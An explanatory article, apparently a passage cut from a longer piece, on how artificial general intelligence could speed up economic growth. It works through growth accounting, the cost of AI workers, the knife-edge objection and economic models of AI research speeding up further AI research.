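# Economic growth after artificial general intelligence: how people and AI systems working together could speed it up

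## Economic growth and what AGI would change

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it with gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted market value of what an economy produces in a year. They divide GDP by population to track living standards. In the United States, GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the tasks people do about as well as they can, might change that pace because firms could build AI workers instead of hiring people. Estimates of AGI's effect range from adding a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth to doubling the size of the economy every year.

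### Where growth comes from

An economy can produce more because more people work in it, because it has more machines and buildings (capital), or because it gets more out of the same people and machines. Growth accounting separates these sources. It usually starts from an equation that turns capital $K$ and labour $L$ into output $Y$:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third. Workers receive the other two thirds. Written in growth rates, the equation becomes a sum:

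$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha g_K + (1-\alpha) g_L$$

Income shares serve as weights because a firm in a competitive market pays roughly as much for an extra unit of an input as the output that unit adds is worth. So 1 percent more capital raises output by about a third of a percent, and 1 percent more labour raises it by about two thirds of a percent. Economists can't observe $g_A$ directly, so they calculate it by subtracting the other two terms from output growth, and call it growth in total factor productivity (TFP). They interpret it as technical progress, though it also includes better management, measurement error and anything else the equation leaves out.

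In the United States, output of private businesses outside farming grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Capital input grew by 2.7 percent and labour input by 1.1 percent. Labour input combines hours worked with changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. With weights of one third for capital and two thirds for labour, capital contributed 0.9 points and labour 0.7, which leaves 1.0 for TFP. The Bureau reports 0.8. Part of the gap is rounding and part is probably the weights. The Stanford growth economist Charles Jones uses a capital share of 38.2 percent in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which brings the combined contribution of the two inputs to 1.7 points, the same as the Bureau's figure for them. TFP growth is the small difference between two larger numbers, so modest changes in method affect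 it noticeably.

The Bureau counts equipment, structures and software as capital, so a data centre full of AI systems doing accountants' work would appear as more capital, even though people used to do that work. Output could then grow rapidly while TFP barely moved, so a low TFP figure would not show that AI was doing little. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, cites work by Coyle and Poquiz showing that GDP also misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

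### What a growth rate does to an economy

Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate turn into large differences in size over time. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives the approximate number of years an economy takes to double. The rule is less accurate at high rates, so the table gives exact results.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years (today = 1) |
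|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 3.2 |
| 13% | 5.7 years | 21 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |
| 100% | 1 year | about 34 million |

The rates of 4.7 and 13 percent come from a path that Jones simulated for an economy with rapidly improving AI. The last row is mostly a warning that a forecast of annual doubling makes sense only for a short run of years, since an economy 34 million times the size of today's is hard to take seriously.

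Popular discussion often confuses a higher level of output with a higher growth rate. Suppose a technology gives an economy a one-time 20 percent increase in output. If it takes ten years to spread, it adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during that time, or about 0.9 points if it takes twenty. Growth then returns to its old rate, though output stays higher than it would have been. To keep growth high, a technology has to keep producing gains.

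### Two percent a year, for 150 years

American GDP per person has grown fairly steadily since the 1870s, at about 2 percent a year, despite slumps and booms. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, tractors and semiconductors all automated work that people had done, but as Jones (2023) points out in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, none of the great inventions of the period raised the long-run growth rate.

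One reading is that AI will also leave growth at about 2 percent. Jones suggests that growth may have stayed at that rate because a major new technology arrived every few decades, in which case AI could be the latest to postpone a slowdown. But the steady growth rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it comes from one country over a period in which no machine could do everything a worker does. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also note that world growth had clearly sped up once before, with the Industrial Revolution.

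Jones, building on the economist Paul Romer's work from 1990, argues that growth can continue because ideas differ from ordinary goods. Only one person at a time can use a given laptop or a given hour of a surgeon's time, but any number of people can use calculus or the design of a Covid-19 vaccine without leaving less for others. Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, whereas one good idea can make all of them more productive. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, and the growth of that stock depends in the long run on how fast the number of people looking for ideas grows.

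Jones splits the 2 percent since the 1950s accordingly. Rising education contributed 0.5 points and a larger share of people in work 0.2. The remaining 1.3 points came from TFP, and Jones breaks that down further: 0.7 from devoting more of the economy to research, 0.3 from putting people and resources to better use, and 0.3 from population growth. (His 1.3 looks high beside the average of 0.8 percent a year for 1987 to 2024 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity, output, and inputs*. Much of that is bookkeeping. Higher productivity leads firms to invest more, and Jones credits the extra capital to productivity, while the Bureau credits it to capital. Dividing 0.8 by labour's two-thirds share gives 1.2.)

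Most of these sources have to run out. Investment in research, software and other intellectual property rose from about 1 percent of American GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent, but neither that share nor years of schooling can rise forever. On this theory only the 0.3 points from population growth could last, and birth rates are falling in most of the world. So the baseline for judging AI may be below 2 percent. If growth would otherwise have fallen towards 0.3 percent, an AI that held it at 2 percent would have made a large difference, even though GDP growth would look normal.

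### How easily machines replace people

Whether a forecast is modest or dramatic depends most on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity. If it is 2, a 10 percent fall in the price of margarine relative to butter raises the ratio of margarine to butter that people buy by about 20 percent. Printer ink and paper have an elasticity close to zero, because nobody uses ink in place of paper, however cheap ink becomes.

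The same idea applies to machines and workers. Economists commonly write it as

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{2}{3}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon - 1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. Set both inputs to 1, then multiply the machines by a hundred and leave the workforce alone. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by about 49 percent, and no quantity of machines can lift it by more than 50. With an elasticity of 1 (the case in the growth-accounting equation above) output rises 4.6-fold. At 2 it rises 16-fold, and if a machine can replace a worker outright, 34-fold. Below 1, in other words, the scarce input sets a ceiling, and the same holds for tasks, where economists call the slow ones weak links.

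Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity of substitution between today's capital and labour at no more than 1. Their central question is whether AI will raise it enough for capital to drive growth on its own. Past data can't settle this, because the machines they cover needed people to run them.

### Rival definitions of AGI and of explosive growth

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Google's definition, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". These definitions differ because some economically valuable work, such as plumbing and nursing, is only partly cognitive. Trammell and Korinek require AGI to do *all* cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Jones goes furthest and imagines AI for mental work and robots for physical work, together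 able to do every task a human can.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses psychologists' tests to compare AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. It deliberately leaves out physical skills and cautions that its measure does not directly predict automation. In *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues, Koh and Legg, instead tie thresholds such as "minimal AGI" to how AI transforms the economy. They argue that the ability of AI agents to work together matters as well as their individual skill. This approach is more relevant to the question about growth, but if an economic transformation is part of what makes something AGI, then "AGI will transform the economy" is true by definition and predicts nothing. "Transformative AI" has the same problem, since forecasters often take it to mean AI that speeds up growth tenfold, according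 to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The ambiguity became visible in September 2026. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had named a definition or a test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the milestone passed years ago by some older definitions, because breadth of ability is separate from level of ability and early chatbots already had the breadth. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked a claim of this kind against five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the definitions based on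 task performance. It could not be judged under the economic definitions, because evidence was lacking on whether AI was replacing labour.

How much AGI would speed up growth depends less on the label than on whether the AI can do physical work, whether it can do all tasks or only most of them, and what it costs. Physical work matters because mental labour makes up only half of the economy's inputs in an illustrative calculation by Jones, which Conversable Economist describes in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, the tasks AI can't do can hold back the rest of the economy. An AI that matched a good lawyer at ten times the lawyer's fee would barely change GDP, which is presumably why Jones adds the words "but more cheaply" in one version of his scenario.

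*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes an economy that is only recovering from a disaster. Tom Davidson set a similar threshold in 2021, growth in world output above 30 percent a year, which is roughly ten times today's rate. The 2023 definition concerns total output, so some of the growth could come from a larger population. It also requires only a single year, so a brief burst of growth from automation would qualify, while 13 percent a year for a generation would not, even though it would multiply output 21-fold. Some growth models produce a singularity, in which growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite at a finite date. Economists generally take that as a sign that the model has left something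 out.

### Three routes to faster growth

AI could add workers, speed up research, or help people make better use of their skills. The kind of evidence differs for each.

The most direct way for AGI to speed up growth is to add workers. Today the workforce grows only as fast as births, migration and retirement allow. If AI systems and robots can do the same jobs as people, firms can expand the workforce by investing, and part of what the new workers produce can pay for more of them. Theory can show the effects of this loop. How fast it could run depends partly on engineering, so data on how long it takes to build chip factories, robots and power stations can help estimate its speed.

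Research produces ideas, so a discovery by an AI laboratory could raise output everywhere at once. Useful evidence about this effect includes how much effort each further advance has taken in the past and trials in which AI systems attempt research. These trials show whether an AI can complete a given project, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a thousand such projects would noticeably affect an economy, since a result may still need physical experiments, regulatory approval and customers.

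The third route keeps people in the work and makes better use of their talent, which has a large historical precedent. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but private employers would hire her only as a legal secretary. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. Jones cites an estimate by Hsieh and colleagues that better use of talent accounted for 40 percent of the growth in income per person over those fifty years. AI might do something comparable for people who have good judgement but lack training in, say, programming or statistics. Experiments that give AI tools to only some workers can measure such gains directly, though usually over hours or weeks and on one kind of task. The gains from reallocation would end once everyone was doing the work that suits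 them best.

The routes can reinforce one another, but their effects on growth differ greatly in the models. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, provided that the machines can also build more machines. Automating research alone might not have this effect.

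## Growth when AI workers can be built like machines

In standard growth theory, an economy can't keep growing just by investing more, because if the number of workers stays the same, each new machine adds less output than the one before. If firms could also buy workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, this limit would disappear. Growth would then depend mainly on how much people save and on what an AI worker costs.

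### Why investment alone runs out

Take an imaginary economy that produces 100 a year with capital worth 200. People save and invest 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Technology and the workforce $\bar{L}$ stay fixed in the growth-accounting equation:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} \bar{L}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

In the first year investment adds 20 and wear removes 10, so capital grows by 5 percent. When capital has doubled to 400, output has risen only to 126, because $2^{1/3}$ is 1.26. Investment is then 25 and wear 20, so capital grows by only 1.3 percent. Growth ends when capital reaches about 566 and output 141, because all investment then goes into replacing worn-out machines. Saving 40 percent of output instead of 20 would let output reach 200, but growth would still end.

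Real economies have escaped this because technology kept making each worker more productive.

### When investment can also buy workers

If AI systems double the workforce overnight at the start, when capital is 200, output rises by a factor of $2^{2/3}$, or 59 percent. Output less than doubles because twice as many workers share the same equipment. The economy now invests 32 a year and loses 10 to wear, so capital initially grows by 11 percent a year instead of 5. After about nine years, capital has doubled to 400 and output is 200. Each worker then has as much equipment as at the start, and capital is again growing by 5 percent a year. Without the new workers, its growth had slowed to 1.3 percent by the time it reached 400.

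To keep growing, the economy has to keep buying AI workers. Suppose each one costs $c$, and there are so many that human workers hardly affect the total. Let $W$ be everything invested, in ordinary capital and AI workers together. Output is highest when a share $\alpha$ of $W$ goes into ordinary capital and the rest into AI workers, which gives

$$Y = A(\alpha W)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)W}{c}\right)^{1-\alpha} = BW, \qquad B = A\,\alpha^{\alpha}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{c}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

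The two exponents on $W$ add up to 1, so doubling $W$ doubles output however large $W$ already is. Economists call this an AK model, because they usually write it as $Y = AK$. If people save a share $s$ of output and a share $\delta$ of $W$ wears out each year, the growth rate is

$$g = sB - \delta$$

An economy that saves 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year grows by 5 percent a year indefinitely if each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. If each dollar of capital produces two dollars of output, the economy grows by 35 percent a year.

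Trammell and Korinek reach the same result from the simpler assumption that a machine can fully replace a worker. The productivity of capital is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If that number rises, growth accelerates, so the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. Trammell and Korinek also show that if robots can build more robots but shops and hospitals still need people, capital can grow rapidly while consumption grows at only a fraction of that rate. With a capital share of one third, 30 percent growth in capital would mean about 10 percent growth in consumption.

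### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three possible drivers of explosive growth: research that improves technology as the economy expands, an AI workforce that grows quickly, and a one-time jump in output from rapid automation. For the AI workforce they estimate how cheap an AI worker would have to be. Using American figures for output, capital and employment, and a labour share of 70 percent, they find that growth passes 30 percent a year if

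$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the threshold is about $15,000. They estimate that an AI worker would cost the same amount, assuming that software is as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, they consider explosive growth unlikely at the hardware prices they used.

The calculation treats wear as negligible, which is hard to accept for computer chips. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves assume in their cost estimate that a chip runs for three years. If a third of the AI workforce and 5 percent of other capital wear out each year, growth with a saving rate of 20 percent falls from 30 percent to about 5 percent. They acknowledge in a footnote that heavy wear would require about twice as much saving.

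The $15,000 also looks too low for this equation. They assume that $60,000 pays for a chip and three years of electricity, and that the chip does the work of about 1.6 brains. That comes to $37,500 per worker, or $12,500 for each year of work. So $15,000 is roughly the cost of one year's work, but the equation should use the cost of adding a worker who lasts three years. The electricity estimate, which is half of the $60,000, is probably generous. The table applies their equation at three prices, with the heavier wear included.

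| Price of an AI worker | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $37,500 | none | 7% |
| $15,000 | 5% | 36% |
| $3,750 | 55% | 135% |

The result is therefore much less certain than the original calculation suggests, but a tenfold fall in price changes it completely. None of these prices includes a robot body, which Erdil and Besiroglu leave out of their calculation, though they mention that industrial robots cost about $100,000 each.

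Firms would start buying AI workers at much higher prices than these. In Trammell and Korinek's model, a robot is worth building once it earns as much per dollar as other equipment does. The United States has about $390,000 of capital per worker. If capital earns one third of income and robots last as long as other equipment, the break-even price is about $780,000. At that price robots would be profitable, but they would produce too little to sustain growth on their own. The break-even price rises with wages, so Trammell and Korinek expect full automation to become profitable eventually even if robots never improve, as long as machines that can do all work can be built at some price.

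### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The research group Epoch AI has measured how quickly the price of a given AI ability falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. The price falls 75-fold a year when an ability is new and 4.7-fold a year after two years. Even the slower rate would take an AI worker from the top row of the table to the bottom one in about a year and a half.

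Other methods give lower figures. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use more text to work through a problem. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates by Erol and colleagues that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

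These figures partly measure different things. Roodman and Bye hold ability fixed and look for the cheapest seller. That is closer to what belongs in the growth equation, since a firm replacing a bookkeeper doesn't need a model that can also prove theorems. But a model that scores well on a test can't necessarily do a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Firms can't buy an AI worker at any price for work that no model can do reliably, even as AI gets cheaper for other work.

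### A workforce that doubles every year

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham asks what would follow if AI workers became plentiful, leaving aside their price. He uses the broad definition of AGI, which includes physical work by robots. He starts with 100 million AI workers, about one for each high-end AI chip likely to exist in 2030, and assumes that they are all in the United States and that their number doubles every year.

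Yearly doubling seems conservative compared with recent trends. Epoch AI reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future. That estimate assumes cheap models, which fall far short of Cunningham's AGI.

Cunningham writes that doubling the workforce each year would raise GDP by a third a year, before capital adjusts, but with the labour share of two thirds that he assumes, the increase would be 59 percent. Doubling the number of AI workers also wouldn't double the workforce at first, because the United States already has about 165 million human workers. Going from 100 to 200 million AI workers would raise the total by 38 percent, from 265 to 365 million, and output by 24 percent. The workforce would come close to doubling each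 year only after about five years, when AI workers far outnumber people.

Cunningham then says that capital will catch up and GDP will "pretty soon" double every year. Growth does rise towards that rate, but slowly. Even if the workforce doubled every year from the start, with 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, growth would rise from 59 percent to about 77 percent after five years and 96 percent after ten. By then each worker would have only about 2 percent of the equipment that an American worker has today. Output can still grow this fast in the model because labour easily replaces capital in the production function. A real construction crew, human or robotic, might build very little with a fiftieth of its usual machinery, so the forecast depends heavily on how fast factories can multiply.

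Cunningham also considers slow adoption. Suppose that actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap to potential output each year, so that half of any gap would take 20 years to close. Potential output is 32 times its starting level after five years, so closing even a small share of the gap adds a lot. Actual output nearly triples, which is consistent with his claim that it would at least double. But this calculation treats the gap as an absolute amount. If firms instead close 3.5 percent of the proportional gap each year, output is only about 40 percent higher after five years.

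### Hanson's model from 2001

The economist Robin Hanson had worked through a similar case a quarter of a century earlier. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumed diminishing returns even when every input expands together: doubling labour, computers and all other capital raises output by only 71 percent. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years. While computers are too expensive to replace people, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once computers take over human work, the growth rate becomes

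$$g = \frac{0.01 + 0.27 \times 0.35}{1 - 0.50 - 0.27} \approx 0.45$$

The top line adds general technical progress to the yearly fall in computer prices (0.35), weighted by the share of output that now depends on computers (0.27). The bottom line magnifies both terms, because people reinvest part of the extra output. At 45 percent a year, the economy doubles every 18 months. If people keep some of the jobs, with a labour share of 5 percent instead of 25, the economy doubles every 27 months.

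Nearly all of this growth comes from falling computer prices. With constant prices, the same equation gives 4.3 percent, no faster than before. Hanson called his assumptions conservative, and those about returns to scale and technical progress were. But he also assumed that the machines never wear out and that firms can build any number of them instantly.

Wages eventually fall in Hanson's model, because nobody will pay a person much more than the cost of a computer that does the same work. A more recent model by the economist Pascual Restrepo also ties pay to the cost of compute. Trammell and Korinek are less certain that wages would fall. If machines are close but imperfect replacements for people, wages can rise rapidly, because abundant machines make the remaining human contribution more valuable. Scarce land or other natural resources could reverse that. Hanson notes that people could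 still grow richer as wages fell, provided they owned a steady share of the capital.

### The knife-edge objection

Sam Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objects that explosive results follow trivially from assuming a convenient value for one number. Let $d$ measure the returns to everything that investment can buy, so that doubling all of it multiplies output by $2^d$. If $d$ is exactly 1, growth continues forever. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to ordinary rates, and if it is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit. Economists call this a knife edge, and nobody can measure $d$ precisely enough to say which side of 1 an AI economy would be on.

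Hammond is right about the very long run, but "eventually" can be a long way off. Suppose that capital, including AI workers, grows by 30 percent a year at first, with 5 percent lost to wear each year and no technical progress. The table shows how much capital can expand before its growth rate halves.

| Returns to investment ($d$) | Expansion before growth falls to 15% |
|---|---|
| 1 | no limit |
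| 0.95 | about 73,000-fold |
| 0.9 | about 270-fold |
| 0.68 | about 6-fold |
| 0.33 (machines alone, today) | about 2.3-fold |

Over the next few decades, it hardly matters whether $d$ is 1 or 0.95, but it matters a great deal whether it is 0.9 or 0.68. Trammell and Korinek's figures suggest a value near the upper end, since natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and investment could expand nearly everything else. In their model, if technology improves at a steady rate $g_A$, long-run growth is $g_A/(1-d)$. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, raising $d$ from 0.33 to 0.95 raises growth from 1.5 to 20 percent. However, if resources prove hard to replace, their share of income would rise as they became scarce, and $d$ would fall.

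That formula also appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who point out that by the same logic, two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income. Both stayed roughly constant, which is some reason for caution about the formula.

Erdil and Besiroglu base their reply to the objection on the effect of research. If doubling research effort eventually improves technology by a factor of $2^r$, then doubling everything, research included, multiplies output by $2^{d+r}$. Growth accelerates whenever $d + r$ is greater than 1. They take $r$ to be about 0.32, from estimates by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy, so a wide range of values for $d$, anything above 0.68, is enough. Hammond expects $r$ to drift towards zero without a major breakthrough. He also argues that returns within one industry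 don't add up across the economy, because a better way to make pizza does little for hamburgers. Even so, he thinks AI could speed up growth dramatically for a time, and doubts only that growth would stay at 30 percent a year.

Some models are very sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. In Hanson's model, when technology improves with experience, lowering the human share of output from 25 percent to 24.1 percent cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24 percent, growth accelerates without limit. Because one percentage point changes the result so much, the model is of little use for predicting how fast the economy will grow, though it may still indicate the direction of change.

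Rapid automation could also produce explosive growth for a while without any of these conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which machines take over 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. People then concentrate on the remaining tenth, putting ten times as much effort into each task. The abundance of the automated tasks raises output by another factor of ten, for a 100-fold increase overall. Spread over ten years, that is 58 percent growth a year, and growth stays above 30 percent a year if the change takes less than about 17 years. But the calculation assumes practically unlimited machine effort on the automated tasks. If AI could add only nine times the existing effort, output could rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated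 workers.

They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives, which on their scale means a probability between 33 and 66 percent. They think it unlikely that regulation, scarce inputs or slow automation would prevent it, giving each a chance of 10 to 33 percent. These obstacles are related, so the chance that at least one of them would prevent explosive growth is lower than if they were independent. For instance, if AI workers turned out to be less valuable than the models assume, firms would automate more slowly and governments would find AI easier to restrict.

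## AI research that speeds up further research

If AI systems could do research, some could work on better AI systems, which would then do more research. This loop might keep speeding up, or it might slow down as the easier discoveries ran out. The outcome depends on a few numbers that economists have tried to measure, with mixed success.

### The idea production function

An idea production function links new knowledge to research effort and to what people already know. Most work on AI uses a version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

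$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot{A}$ is how much it improves in a year, $R$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles annual progress if $\lambda$ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if $\lambda$ is 0.5, because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\phi$ measures how existing knowledge affects further research. It is positive if old discoveries help researchers make new ones, and negative if they mostly leave harder problems to solve.

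Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology:

$$g_A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{\phi-1}$$

If $\phi$ is below 1, this rate falls as technology advances, unless research effort grows. It stays steady when the rise in $R^{\lambda}$, at $\lambda g_R$ a year, exactly offsets the fall in $A^{\phi-1}$, at $(1-\phi)g_A$ a year. So

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda\, g_R}{1-\phi}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$, research effort that grows by 3 percent a year yields 1 percent annual growth in technology, and effort that grows by 30 percent yields 10 percent. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth: research drives growth, but research effort must keep growing for technology to grow at a steady rate.

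Technological growth would take years to reach the higher rate. If growth in research effort jumped from 3 to 30 percent a year, then after about seven years technology would be growing by 5 percent a year, and after about fifteen by 9 percent. A one-time increase in effort raises growth only temporarily. Ten times as many researchers would raise growth from 1 to 10 percent at first, but that rate would halve within four years, and technology would end up about 2.2 times as advanced as it would have been otherwise.

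The ratio $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ is the number of times technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. Erdil and Besiroglu call it $r$ in their reply to the knife-edge objection. The values above give a ratio of one third, close to their figure of 0.32 for the American economy.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They found that research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply across industries, products and firms. For example, doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They conclude that growth has stayed roughly exponential because large increases in research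 effort have offset the decline in productivity.

Research can remain productive even as ideas get harder to find, as the chip industry shows. Transistor density doubled about every two years, or some 22 times over 45 years, while the research workforce doubled only about four times. That puts $r$ at around 5, compared with one third for the whole economy. The return to adding researchers alone would be lower, because Bloom and colleagues measure effort by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. This matters for AI because software companies might soon have far more researchers but not far more chips.

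### When AI researchers improve AI

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains a common way to model this. The amount of AI labour is the available compute, $C$, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, $A$. Putting $R = CA$ into the equation for the growth rate gives

$$g_A = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda+\phi-1}$$

If compute stays constant, growth accelerates when $\lambda + \phi > 1$, or equivalently $r > 1$. This means that doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI, so each round of discoveries adds more AI labour than the next round needs. If $r < 1$, each round adds too little for the next, and progress slows even though human researchers aren't holding it up.

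Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that machines able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, because returns to research may diminish too quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of $r$, whose central values range from 0.83 for computer chess, through about 1.2 for image recognition, to 1.9 for language models. The table applies these values to an AI whose efficiency first doubles after 4.5 months, with $\lambda = 1$ and no additional compute.

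| Return to research ($r$) | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (whole economy) | 4 times as long | about 131,000 years |
| 0.83 (computer chess) | 15% longer | 7.7 years |
| 1 | the same | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 (image recognition) | 11% shorter | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 (language models) | 28% shorter | 1.3 years |

A value slightly below 1 would still allow several years of rapid progress, so whether the loop accelerates matters far less than whether the value is 0.33 or 0.83.

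Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average estimates for three fields of AI research and calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their average for $\lambda$ is 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers would make more than twice as much progress. Jones's equation normally excludes this because extra researchers tend to get in one another's way. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 and keeping the same $r$ only lengthens the time to a tenfold rise to nearly two years.

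The estimates of $r$ are a bigger problem. For two of the three fields, the 90 percent range extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues say the estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and because a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

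### A network of research sectors

Advances in one field help researchers in others. Better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers working on software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network of sectors, in which discoveries and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. They combine this technological loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating whatever its rate, if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

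An example with two sectors shows how this can work. Suppose the amount of AI labour is proportional to the quality of software multiplied by the quality of chips, and AI contributes a share $f$ of the research in each field. If $S$ stands for software and $H$ for hardware, progress accelerates when

$$f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1$$

If software research has a return of 0.9, the loop from software research alone slows down even when AI does all of the work. If AI also does 5 percent of chip research, where the return is about 5, this adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.15, so the loop accelerates. These are not the values Davidson and colleagues use, and the sum leaves out the years a new chip takes to reach a data centre. But the example shows why a little automation in a field with high returns can matter as much as a large improvement in software research.

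In one simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of research in the other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. The result depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find in each sector, how much of the research AI does, how strongly the sectors help one another, and how much of the extra output goes into more research. The simulation takes it as given that software research no longer needs people, a larger change than the 5 percent in other sectors, so it doesn't predict when a singularity would occur.

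Cunningham and colleagues apply the same framework to the economic loop. Better AI raises output, and higher output pays for more data and for more compute to train AI, run experiments and run AI researchers. The strength of a chain is the product of the responses at each step. If a 10 percent improvement in AI raised output by only 1 percent, a chain in which every other step responded one for one would add only 0.1 to the total that has to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop. A single company can already run a small economic loop by selling a better model and buying chips with the revenue.

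Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The limit set by human work rises as people concentrate on fewer tasks, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example of rapid automation. With the same elasticity of 0.5, halving the share of research tasks that need people raises that limit fourfold. A bottleneck that keeps shrinking can therefore allow progress to accelerate, even if automation is never complete. It is unclear whether the bottleneck would shrink fast enough, because there is no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, as Chan and colleagues note.

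### Efficiency and capability

Most of these models treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, if they were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model resembles Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy. It separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks with each unit of compute.

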